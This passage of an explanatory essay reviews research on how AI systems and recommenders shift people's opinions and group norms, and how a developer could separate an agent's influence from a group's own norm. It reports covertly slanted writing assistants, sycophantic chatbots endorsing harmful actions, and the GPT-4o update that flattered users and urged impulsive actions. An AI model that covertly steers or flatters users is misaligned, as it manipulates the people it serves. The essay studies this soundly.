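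Glickman and Sharot's numbers also give a rough estimate of feedback strength. The network answered "more sad" about 15 percentage points more often than people did on their own, and by the last block people had moved 11.5 points, so b ≈ 0.75. Averaged over the whole session, b is about 0.4. In a different task, 50 people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right, alongside an algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 points. Their own estimates rose by 5 points, so b was only about 0.2. People may have resisted more here because the error was larger and easier to notice. Feedback strength seems to depend heavily on the task, and the forum's 0.8 is at the high end of these estimates.

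The experiment covers only one pass through the feedback loop. The researchers trained the network on the first group's judgements but did not retrain it on the more biased judgements of the people who had used it, so the long-run shift could be larger.

Judging faces is also different from judging what people should do. Of these experiments, the one that came closest to measuring a social expectation used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. When the researchers asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager, viewed some of the images, and chose again. The share who picked a white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, while it fell slightly in a control group that viewed abstract patterns. This is a change in empirical expectations, but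 it doesn't show that participants thought financial managers ought to be white men.

### Opinions from a writing assistant

An agent can also influence people while helping them express themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. They could accept or ignore the suggested words, and the task took about six minutes.

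The assistant changed what people wrote more than it changed the opinions they later reported. The average opinion in the posts, as rated by independent judges, moved half a standard deviation toward the assistant's side. In a survey after the task, attitudes had moved by about a fifth of a standard deviation. For example, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. An agent that learned its users' opinions from the posts would therefore greatly overestimate how far they had changed their minds, partly because the posts would contain its own suggestions.

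Convenience explains some of the effect on writing, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely. But the writing of those who spent four to six minutes still shifted toward the assistant's view by a third of a standard deviation, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Few noticed the slant, and even among people who probably disagreed with the assistant, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

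Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants what they had thought before the task. These answers differed by about 0.14 standard deviations depending on which assistant participants had used, although random assignment should have made the groups' earlier views nearly equal. People apparently misremembered their old opinions as closer to their new ones. A forum's developer would run into the same problem when asking members what they used to think in order to recover the norm from before the agent influenced it.

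One explanation that Jakesch and colleagues consider is self-perception, in which people infer their opinions from what they have just written. A 2026 follow-up in *Science Advances* by Mor Naaman, one of the original researchers, and his team suggests that self-perception is only part of the explanation, since reading the suggestions was apparently enough to shift some people's views. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote about topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. The shift included people who had accepted none of the suggestions, presumably because they disagreed with them.

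Naaman told Scientific American that warning participants about the bias, before or afterwards, made no difference. Warnings did help in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment in which people classified tissue samples with a biased AI and then without it. The results may differ because a careful person can check a classification by looking at the tissue sample, but has no comparable way to check her view of the death penalty.

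These studies measured what people expressed and what they personally thought. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought other people believed or approved of, though the forum's assistant would change those perceptions most directly.

### Habits that carry over to other people

A chatbot may also affect how its users treat one another without ever expressing a view on how they should. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this *norm leakage* in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*. Someone who gets good results by giving a chatbot curt orders, and never has to apologise or explain herself to it, might start to treat people the same way.

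The most direct evidence cited is a set of experiments by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 participants. Everyone talked to GPT-4, but some believed they were talking to a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI used more demanding language and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. Because the model was the same in both conditions, the difference must come from what people believed about their partner. But the comparison doesn't establish whether talking to an AI made people harsher or talking to "Alex" made them kinder.

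Gu and colleagues also describe experiments on cooperation and punishment. In economic games with 4,171 people, Harrell and Traeger found that players who met uncooperative bots later cooperated less with other people. Zhang and colleagues found that people whom an AI had treated unfairly were less willing to punish a human wrongdoer who had no part in that treatment. This second result would matter for any agent that infers norms from sanctions. If the agent's own conduct makes members less inclined to object, it may interpret the drop in objections as a sign that they have become more tolerant.

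Flattery may strengthen these effects. Cheng and colleagues found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including some manipulative or harmful actions. After one conversation with a flattering model, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it, and more certain that they were right. They also trusted the flattering models more and preferred them to the others. A developer who trains a model on users' approval would therefore reinforce the flattery that makes users less accommodating to one another.

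The effect could also go in the opposite direction. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may practise patience with a chatbot and that some systems model politeness. They also acknowledge that messaging apps were already making people brief and direct. They present norm leakage as a hypothesis because most of the evidence comes from short experiments.

### Words in speech, and what lasts

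Changes in vocabulary are easier to follow over several years. Yakura and colleagues analysed 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other audio recorded before and after ChatGPT's release. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that speakers increasingly used words typical of language models, such as "delve", "realm" and "meticulous", even in religious podcasts.

The timing suggests that the models contributed, but the study was not an experiment, and nobody knows which speakers had used a chatbot. Some may have read from scripts that ChatGPT had drafted. Others may have picked up the words from colleagues, which would still be indirect influence from the models, even if those colleagues had never used one. In either case, the study measured only how people expressed themselves, and someone can start saying "delve" without changing her mind about anything.

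A study at Washington University in St. Louis comes closer to showing a lasting norm. Participants played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Communications of the ACM reports that people who thought their choices would help train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, because they wanted to teach it fairness. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved.

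These players changed their behavior because they knew an agent was learning from them, not because they were copying one. On the forum, members who know that the assistant reads their threads might object to shop links more loudly, and some might keep up the habit. The assistant could then influence the norm without giving any advice.

Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the biases in their experiments last. A single session overstates the change in a norm if such effects fade within hours, but may understate it if people return to the agent every day. Gu and colleagues cite a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which people who used a chatbot more reported socialising less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so its heavy users may already have been withdrawing from others.

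## Has the loop been observed in systems people use?

Most of these experiments stop before the agent has learned anything from the people it influenced. Deployed systems run for years and keep learning, so they are the natural place to look for the whole loop. A full demonstration has to establish three things:

1. The system changed what its users did or thought.
2. The system then learned from the changed behaviour.
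3. Its later outputs were different as a result.

Each claim needs a comparison, since users might have changed anyway and the developer might have altered the system for other reasons.

Few outsiders have the records to make these comparisons. Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that examine the feedback itself, and those studies use real data only to check theoretical models.

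### Recommenders in simulation

Researchers have studied recommender systems for longer than chatbots. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) separates the often confused ideas of a *filter bubble*, in which the system shows a narrow selection of content, and an *echo chamber*, in which a user's interest in something grows or shrinks because she keeps seeing it.

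In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and she clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% when μ = 0 and rises with μ. Each click adds a small amount δ to her interest, and each showing without a click subtracts δ. If δ = 0.01 and μ starts at 0.5, she clicks 62% of the time at first. Her interest slowly rises because she clicks more often than not. After roughly 300 showings, μ is about 2 and she clicks 88% of the time. If μ starts at −0.5, her interest usually falls, and she comes to dislike the item.

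Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items, with five items shown in each of 5,000 rounds. With every method except random selection, the system soon settled on five items, and the user's strongest interests narrowed to the same five. A system given the user's exact interests narrowed them faster than systems that had to learn from clicks. Adding a little noise to its choices sped up the narrowing, because by chance it found items that strengthened the user's interest more quickly. More noise slowed the narrowing, as did a steady supply of new items for most methods.

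The paper claims that interest in every item in this simulation goes to an extreme, but that seems to be wrong for about half of them. The researchers drew δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01. When δ is negative, a click lowers the user's interest, as when someone tires of a song, so her interest keeps returning to the middle. The runaway effect therefore depends on people liking things more the more they choose them, which is true of only some content.

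*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), by contrast, simulates one hundred users whose preferences never change. They choose items based partly on how much they expect to like them and partly on their position in the recommended list. An item in tenth place has to look more than six times as good as the one in first place to be chosen over it. The researchers measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped and compared this with the overlap under an ideal system that knew everyone's true preferences.

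When the system trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. When it retrained every round on all the data so far, the excess similarity kept growing, with no corresponding benefit to users. The users it served worst generally became most like their nearest neighbour. An agent that inferred norms from behaviour would conclude that these users had come to agree, although their tastes had not changed.

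Both simulations contain the whole loop because the researchers built it in. They show what the loop could look like, but not whether real users respond this way. In one field study by Fleder and colleagues, described by Pedreschi and colleagues, people who saw recommendations on a music service bought more, and their purchases became more alike. The study doesn't track what the recommender then learned from this change in behaviour.

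### YouTube with and without the viewer's choices

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's own choices. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel that recorded desktop browsing in 2021 and 2022, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar.

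The accounts that followed recommendations generally watched less partisan videos than the real person had, and the gap was widest for people with the most extreme histories. The accounts' viewing also didn't become more extreme as the session went on. If anything, the recommender pulled heavy partisan viewers toward the middle.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate viewer watches. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30, but it still showed a few far-right videos at the end of the 90-video test. Accounts with a long far-right history were shown more of them.

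This second result is more relevant to the loop because it shows that YouTube's outputs quickly follow a change in viewing. However, the researchers changed what the accounts watched, and automated accounts have no opinions to measure, so the experiment can't show whether YouTube ever changes a person.

The comparison is also limited as a way to find the norm that would exist without recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat a person's real viewing as evidence of her own preferences, but she watched those videos on YouTube, with recommendations beside them. If years of recommendations had already shaped her taste, the method would count their influence as her own preference. The study also doesn't cover YouTube before 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce the viewing of borderline content.

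### Experiments that measured opinions

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured people's opinions as well as what they watched. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of four recommendations. For some participants, each list had two videos from each side of the debate. For the others, three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched.

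Compared with balanced lists, the slanted lists led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. Opinions barely changed. The researchers could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and most of their estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were small shifts to the right in the third experiment, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative. A fourth experiment assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, which also had little effect on attitudes.

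The videos themselves could persuade people. Among moderates, starting with an assigned liberal or conservative video moved opinions by two or three times the smallest shift that the researchers could reliably detect from the recommendations. The slanted lists may have had so little effect because they changed viewing only modestly. A difference of 12 percentage points over four choices is about half a video.

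Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the platform, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of months of viewing or effects on a small vulnerable group. The platform also did not retrain on participants' choices, so the experiments test only whether recommendations change users.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment on people's own X feeds. Participants installed a browser extension that, for a week, moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down their feeds. Seeing more of these posts made participants feel more hostile to the opposing party, and seeing fewer made them feel less hostile.

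An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this helps explain the mixed results of earlier experiments. Changing the ideological balance of a feed often does little, but changing the amount of hostility has a measurable effect. The expert also cautions that the experiment ran during the most heated part of the 2024 US election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

### The feed that people could not switch off

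The strongest field evidence of a lasting change comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X (4,965, according to Nature Asia) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

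*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that switching the algorithm on made people use X more and moved their opinions on current issues to the right. The share who prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, rose by 4.7 percentage points, and the share who thought the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable rose by 5.5 points. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

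Gauthier and colleagues propose that X's algorithm promotes conservative content, and that people who see it start to follow conservative activists. They keep following these accounts after the algorithm is turned off, and the accounts keep supplying similar posts, so part of the change persists. Similarly, on the forum with a moving start, acceptance of shop links stayed at 80% after the developer withdrew the assistant.

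This experiment comes close to demonstrating the full loop. The algorithm changed what users believed and whom they followed, and the new follows then affected what they saw. But a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts without learning anything. The experiment compared two kinds of feed, not successive versions of the ranking model, so it doesn't show whether X's algorithm learned from the new follows and recommended different posts as a result.

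The result also changes how to interpret earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which found no political effects from switching the algorithm off. Those experiments measured how far people recovered during the study, so they could entirely miss effects that persist after the algorithm is gone. People may have shown no change because the algorithm had never affected them or because its effects had lasted.

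### Why the results differ

These studies disagree less than they seem to from their headlines, because they measured different things. What people watch or follow changes easily. Their opinions on current issues changed in some experiments and not in others. In the X experiment, people's party allegiance did not change, and the University of St.Gallen suggests that such deeper identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. If recommendations change what people watch but not their party allegiance, readers could see that as a success or a failure, depending on which outcome they care about.

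The length of exposure also varied, from 23 minutes on the imitation YouTube to seven weeks on X, but that doesn't fully explain the different results. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. By contrast, a single week of seeing more hostile or less hostile posts changed how people felt about the other party.

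People's own choices can strengthen or weaken the loop. On the imitation YouTube, liberals and conservatives chose more videos from their own side than chance would predict, whichever lists they received. Moderates who began with a conservative gun-control video and received slanted lists watched for almost five minutes less than those with balanced lists, perhaps because they disliked the videos offered. People who leave a slanted system limit its effect on themselves, but the system then learns only from those who stay.

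An average can also hide effects that go in opposite directions or are concentrated in a few users. If a recommender changed 2% of its users a great deal and did not change the rest, researchers would probably find no effect in an experiment with a few thousand people. Williams and colleagues trained language models on simulated users, and the models learned to treat such a minority differently, but none of these field studies was designed to look for a minority like this.

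This evidence has a larger gap when applied to an agent that learns norms. Norms depend on what people believe others in their own group expect or approve of, and the results described here cover viewing, policy opinions and feelings about political opponents, but not those beliefs.

### ChatGPT users before and after an update

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among things that other people made, a chatbot writes its own answers and often gives everyone the same kind of answer. Qiu and colleagues, whose model of lock-in was described earlier, also looked for signs of the loop in real conversations. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. It covers about a year and contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. The researchers removed about 98,000 conversations that began with nearly identical text, since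 most of these probably came from software rather than people.

To find out whether users' own messages became less diverse, they extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree that groups specific concepts into larger and larger clusters. They then used a language model to pick out the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and focused on these.

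Their main measure, *lineage diversity*, takes two concepts at random from users' messages and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. If |T| is the number of concepts in the tree and |C| the number in that cluster, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of |T|/|C|) / log |T|

The score is 1 if random pairs share no cluster smaller than the whole tree, and 0 if every message contains the same concept. It would be 0.5 if every pair fell within a cluster of about 2,300 concepts.

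The average in this formula gives heavy weight to exact repetition. Suppose 99% of pairs are unrelated and 1% are the same concept twice. For the identical pairs, |T|/|C| is 5.4 million, which raises the average to about 54,000 and cuts the score from 1 to 0.30. A modest increase in repeated concepts could therefore look like a general loss of diversity. Qiu and colleagues checked their result with other measures, including one that compares the topics of whole conversations. These mostly showed changes in the same direction, but less consistently.

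Qiu and colleagues first looked for a trend over the whole period, and found that the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suggest that some users may have learned to exploit the models' versatility, or that people may have moved certain kinds of work from one model to the other. They doubt that such a shift can explain the difference in moral and political concepts, and leave the cause open.

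They then tested whether the trend in diversity changed on the dates when the website replaced one version of a model with a newer one. They reasoned that outside influences usually change gradually, so a sudden bend on exactly that date probably has something to do with the new version. The data allowed three such tests, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, diversity turned downward after all three updates. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, however, four of the five other measures showed no significant fall, and one of those four rose slightly.

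A change in the mix of users could produce the same pattern. If a new version attracted people who wanted help with the same kind of task, the messages as a whole would become more alike without any individual changing. To check this, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were, the language they wrote in and how long they had used the site. All six measures fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The most active users may also differ from everyone else.

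Even a real effect on individuals might not come from a feedback loop. People write many of their messages in response to the model's last answer. If a new version gives more uniform answers, the follow-up questions will become more uniform the same day, even though nobody's views have changed and the model may have learned nothing from its users. A version that refused more political questions could also narrow what people asked about.

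Qiu and colleagues could not observe the learning itself. They assume that each new version was trained on recent data from people whom earlier versions had influenced. This is plausible, but they didn't have OpenAI's training data, and the WildChat conversations may not have been part of it. Their analysis offers suggestive evidence that new versions changed what users wrote, but no direct evidence that users' earlier changes caused the new versions' behavior. They call their results early-stage and say that companies with their own chatbots could run much better tests.

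### User ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI has described the learning step in one of its own systems. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

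OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The warning signs before release were easy to overlook because the model did well in automated tests and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway.

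This account shows that a widely used model was trained partly on ratings from ordinary users. Those ratings probably helped change the model's behaviour, but how much is uncertain because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The result resembles what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users, but it involved real people and a far larger scale.

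This case lacks evidence that ChatGPT had changed what its users approved of. People may already have enjoyed flattery, in which case the model was learning an existing taste. The loop would be complete only if talking to earlier versions had made users like agreeable answers more and therefore rate them more highly. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer flattering models, but their finding doesn't show that using these models strengthens the preference. A company with several years of ratings could check whether long-standing users rate flattery more highly than newcomers do, though the people who stay may have liked it more from the beginning.

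### Agents among users, and agents among agents

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a clearer case of one-way influence, from users to the agent. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* that a small group had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. Some of the offensive posts did not require learning, because Tay would repeat text when a user asked it to.

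The attackers already wanted those messages, and there is no evidence that Tay's posts changed what anyone on Twitter found acceptable. The episode therefore shows users changing an agent's output, but not the agent changing the group's norms, which would close the loop. It also shows that an agent can badly misjudge a group if anyone can supply the evidence it uses to learn the group's norms. For example, a forum assistant with the same weakness could mistake ten determined sellers for a majority.

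The closest real counterpart to that assistant would be an agent that keeps one memory for a whole community or workplace and consults it whenever a member asks a question. Little published research follows such an agent and its users over time. There is a large public record of Moltbook, however, a forum whose members are AI agents and which opened in early 2026. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit to see whether agents respond when others object to what they have written.

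Replies to other comments, where most arguments take place, made up 66.3% of comments on Reddit but only 6.4% on Moltbook. When someone challenged a comment, its author returned to the exchange 40.9% of the time on Reddit and 1.2% of the time on Moltbook. The researchers found 171 challenges in Moltbook's philosophy community. Only two received a reply, and neither reply corrected the original comment.

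The researchers found challenges and corrections by searching for phrases such as "that's wrong" and "fair point". This could miss ones that agents worded differently, so two language models and a human annotator also judged the exchanges. The gap remained large. GPT-5.4, for example, found substantive corrections after 47.4% of the challenges on Reddit and 2.4% of those on Moltbook. The Reddit data came from well-established communities and the Moltbook data from the site's first few weeks, but the pattern was the same when the researchers looked only at the first six months of each Reddit community.

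The agents were usually able to correct themselves, and the few that returned often did so properly. In a controlled test, the agent had to see the criticism to correct itself, and a notification that someone had replied was not enough. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem more to the platform's design than to the models. They also stress that they studied one deployment, which may not be typical of agents in general.

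Moltbook's members are agents, so it can't show agents changing a human group. It does show that deployed agents can fail to observe how others respond to them, which the theory assumes they do. In *NormGym*, agents learned most about a rule when others penalised them for breaking it. An agent that posts an answer and never looks at the thread again can't learn this way. If the woodworking forum's assistant worked like this, it could keep telling newcomers that shop links are welcome while members complained under every answer, and its memory would contain no record of the complaints.

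## Can the agent's influence be separated from the group's own norm?

Once an agent is in use, nobody can directly observe what the group's norm would be without its influence, so a developer has to infer it. However long her record of the group's behaviour, she also needs to know what the agent told people, and those messages must have varied for reasons unrelated to the group.

### One record, several histories

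Suppose the developer of the forum's assistant has only its first three weekly observations of the share of members who accept shop links: 0.40, 0.44 and 0.472. The share rose by 0.04 and then by 0.032, so the second rise was 0.8 times the first. If the forum's original equation holds, this ratio is the feedback strength b.

The same figures don't reveal the uninfluenced norm n*. They fit the line

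next x = 0.12 + 0.8x

where the 0.12 combines the members' own norm with the assistant's lean c, since it equals 0.2n* + 0.8c. A norm of 0.40 and a lean of 0.05 add up to 0.12, but so do a norm of 0.60 and no lean at all. In the second case, a quarrel over one aggressive seller might have temporarily pushed acceptance down to 0.40, and members were returning to a view they had long held. Both histories produce the same figures every week and end at 0.60.

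Even the value of b is uncertain. In a forum with no assistant, members might close a fifth of the gap to 0.60 each week because habits change slowly. The observations would be identical, but the ratio of 0.8 would measure the members' inertia.

### What a log of messages adds

Now suppose the developer also knows that members heard 0.45 in the first week and 0.49 in the second. She can pair each message with the share that followed it, which gives (0.45, 0.44) and (0.49, 0.472). The line through these points has slope b = 0.032/0.04 = 0.8 and intercept 0.44 − 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.08. The intercept equals (1 − b)n*, so n* = 0.08/0.2 = 0.40. The lean no longer distorts the estimate because the messages already include it.

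The assistant's lean is in its tone, so the developer would have to store its answers and ask some readers what share of members each answer seemed to imply.

Hardt proves a general version of the calculation from successive observations. Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be three successive models, each of which makes many predictions. Without regularisation, the feedback strength is

b = ⟨f₂ − f₁, f₁ − f₀⟩ / ‖f₁ − f₀‖²

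The numerator is the average product of the two changes in each prediction, and the denominator is the average square of the first change. For a single number, this is the ratio of successive changes. The part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model is then f₁ − bf₀. Two rounds of retraining are enough, and the models don't need to have converged.

The result assumes that the developer deploys exactly the model she fitted, but the forum's assistant adds a lean to its estimate. Hardt's formula would therefore give 0.12 for the members' own part (0.44 − 0.8 × 0.40), and dividing by 0.2 gives a norm of 0.60. This calculation attributes the assistant's entire long-run influence to the group.

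Both calculations also work only while the estimates are changing. Once the forum has settled, every week gives the same pair, (0.65, 0.60). That pair fits a norm of 0.40 with b = 0.8, a norm of 0.55 with b = 0.5, or a norm of 0.60 among members who ignore the assistant. An auditor who has logs only from after the forum settled therefore can't recover the norm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them.

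### When the log misleads

If members' starting point moves with the current norm, the pairs become (0.45, 0.44) and (0.49, 0.48). The slope is 1, so the developer would have to divide by zero to find n*. The original norm no longer appears in the equation, so later data from the same process cannot recover it.

The error is harder to notice when members' starting point moves only partly with the norm. In the halfway forum, where members give equal weight to the current norm and their original one, the second pair is (0.49, 0.476). The slope is then 0.9, and the calculation gives a norm of 0.35, which is believable but five points too low. The error arises because the message is always the current share plus 0.05, so the log can't be used to separate members' response to the message from their response to the norm they see around them.

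Ordinary drift also makes the calculation unreliable. If professional joiners raise the uninfluenced norm from 0.40 to 0.45 in the second week, the observed share reaches 0.482 instead of 0.472. The ratio of changes is then 1.05, which would suggest a runaway loop. Hardt explains that if either the model-independent part or the feedback strength varies over time, each change contains extra terms, so the ratio isolates the feedback only with further assumptions about how they vary.

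These examples also leave out sampling error. If the assistant's weekly estimate is typically off by three points, the error is about as large as the changes the developer is trying to compare. She would need many more weeks of data or larger differences between messages.

### Predictions that always follow the same rule

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study the same difficulty for predictions about individuals. Each person has features x, receives a prediction ŷ and then has an outcome Y that may depend on both. The aim is to find

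E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. This can differ from the average among people who happened to receive that prediction.

Without a record of the predictions, nobody can estimate their effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that even a record isn't enough if the system always gives the same prediction to people with the same features. Suppose the assistant tells shop owners that 70% of members accept links and tells hobbyists that 30% do. If shop owners later turn out to be more accepting, they may have been so already, or they may have believed the assistant. Nobody can tell which from the data, because no hobbyist ever heard the higher figure.

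Random variation in the predictions makes it possible to separate the agent's influence from the group's own norm. Some systems already add noise to protect privacy, and the same noise would help measure that influence. If the noise is small, however, it shows only how people respond to small changes.

The developer can also compare sections of the forum on either side of a threshold. Suppose the assistant says "go ahead" in sections where it estimates that at least half of members accept links, and "ask a moderator" elsewhere. Sections with estimates of 49% and 51% should have almost the same norm, so a sudden difference in later behaviour between them probably comes from the advice. This measures the effect near the threshold, and the developer can extend it to a section at 10% only by assuming that the advice has the same effect there.

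The third possibility is that the model's predictions follow a more complicated pattern than people's own behaviour. If acceptance on its own rises in a straight line with years of membership, but the assistant's forecast follows a curve, any curve in later acceptance must come from the forecast. This is weak support for conclusions about norms, because the developer has to know in advance what pattern the members' own behaviour follows.

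Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census income data with simulated effects of prediction. A model that used the logged predictions as an input worked well after the deployed system changed if one of the three conditions held, but that input made its forecasts worse if none did. Their theory treats each person's outcome as independent of what others were told and leaves spillover between people to future work. A norm depends on such spillover, so the developer has to account for it in the design of her experiment.

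### Varying what the group hears

The developer can randomly raise or lower the assistant's message by a few points each week. This random change is unrelated to who joined the forum or how the norm was already changing. She can then relate each week's share to the previous week's message and share, which separates members' response to the assistant from their response to one another. In the halfway forum, this gives the correct norm of 0.40. With a fully moving start, it gives b but still not n*.

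Randomising between members of one forum would produce more data, but members talk to each other, and in Wu and colleagues' opinion model such talk was enough to move someone who ignored the platform. Suppose the assistant gives half of the members a figure ten points higher than it gives the other half, and a quarter of its influence reaches members second-hand, from people in either half. After a week, acceptance differs by 6 points between the halves, which gives an estimate of 0.6 for b. That estimate is too low, because raising the figure by ten points for everyone would have raised acceptance by 8 points.

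Comparing whole forums avoids most of this problem. If the developer randomly chooses which forums get the assistant, the forums without it show how the norm would have changed anyway. She needs many forums in each condition, because any two may differ for reasons unrelated to the assistant. People who belong to several forums can still carry the altered norm into those without the assistant, and members there may use similar chatbots elsewhere.

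The assistant can also connect the forums if a single model serves both. Suppose two forums each have an uninfluenced norm of 0.40 and b = 0.8. The model learns from their average and applies the usual lean of 0.05 in only one of them. That forum settles at 0.52 and the other at 0.48, a difference of 4 points, although the lean would have moved a forum with its own model by 20. The forum without the lean is no longer a valid control, because the shared estimate has raised its norm by 8 points. To avoid this, the developer has to keep training data and memory separate for each condition, as well as members.

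### Withdrawing the agent and asking beforehand

Removing the agent for a period measures how much of its effect disappears. If the developer removes the assistant from the halfway forum after ten weeks, acceptance falls from 0.66 to 0.53 in the first week and to 0.465 in the second. Each drop is half the previous one, so acceptance is approaching 0.40. Two weeks without the assistant are therefore enough to recover the group's own norm, which was estimated incorrectly from the message log.

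If the starting point moves fully, withdrawing the agent doesn't help separate its influence from the group's own norm, because acceptance stays at 0.80, just as it would if members had always held that norm. Withdrawal is also rarely complete, since old answers remain in the threads, regulars keep quoting them, and some members will ask another chatbot the same question.

Only evidence from before the agent arrived, or from groups it never reached, can resolve this case. Before launch, the developer could ask members whether they accept shop links, whether they think others do, and whether they think others would disapprove. She needs all three answers because the assistant may change some and not others. Asking later is less reliable because members may misremember their earlier opinions, as people apparently did in the co-writing experiment.

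A survey taken before launch goes out of date as the forum's membership changes. The developer could keep surveying newcomers before they first use the assistant, but many will already have read threads by members the assistant influenced. Newcomers may also differ from established members, and asking them about shop links may make them think harder about the issue.

Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, proposes a different comparison for AI systems that infer people's mental states. A system could make an inference without showing it, show it without acting on it, or use it to decide what to do. Under the first condition, the forum assistant would estimate the norm but give members no advice about it. A later survey could then test the estimate's accuracy without also measuring the assistant's influence.

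Kim argues that a system's influence can make its accuracy score too low or too high. If a system correctly predicts that someone will withdraw from social life and then helps her avoid it, the prediction looks wrong. If the system instead steers her away from unfamiliar activities until she does withdraw, the prediction looks accurate. The article reports no experiment.

### Detecting drift that a model causes

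Standard drift detection methods can show that data have changed, but not whether the model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard, a test for whether it did.

The test temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It divides the cases into bands by some feature and labels alternate bands 1 and 0. After a set number of cases, it swaps the labels. If predictions are self-fulfilling, cases of a given class should become more common while the pattern gives them the label that triggers the feedback, and less common after the swap. A statistical test then compares the changes under the two labellings. Drift from other causes should usually affect both alike.

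In synthetic data, the test detected feedback more often when it kept each pattern in place for longer, because the effect had more time to build up. It worked less well when the ordinary model still handled many cases. Gower-Winter and colleagues also report good results on three datasets to which they added simulated feedback.

The rate of false alarms ranged from 0% to 20% in runs with no feedback. The significance level was set at 1%, so a rate near 20% is far higher than intended, though the researchers consider these results promising. A positive result also means only that the predictions probably influence the data. It doesn't show how strong the influence is or what the group would have done otherwise. To run this test in the forum, the developer would have to let the assistant give some members advice unrelated to its best estimate.

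### Measuring how far an agent could move people

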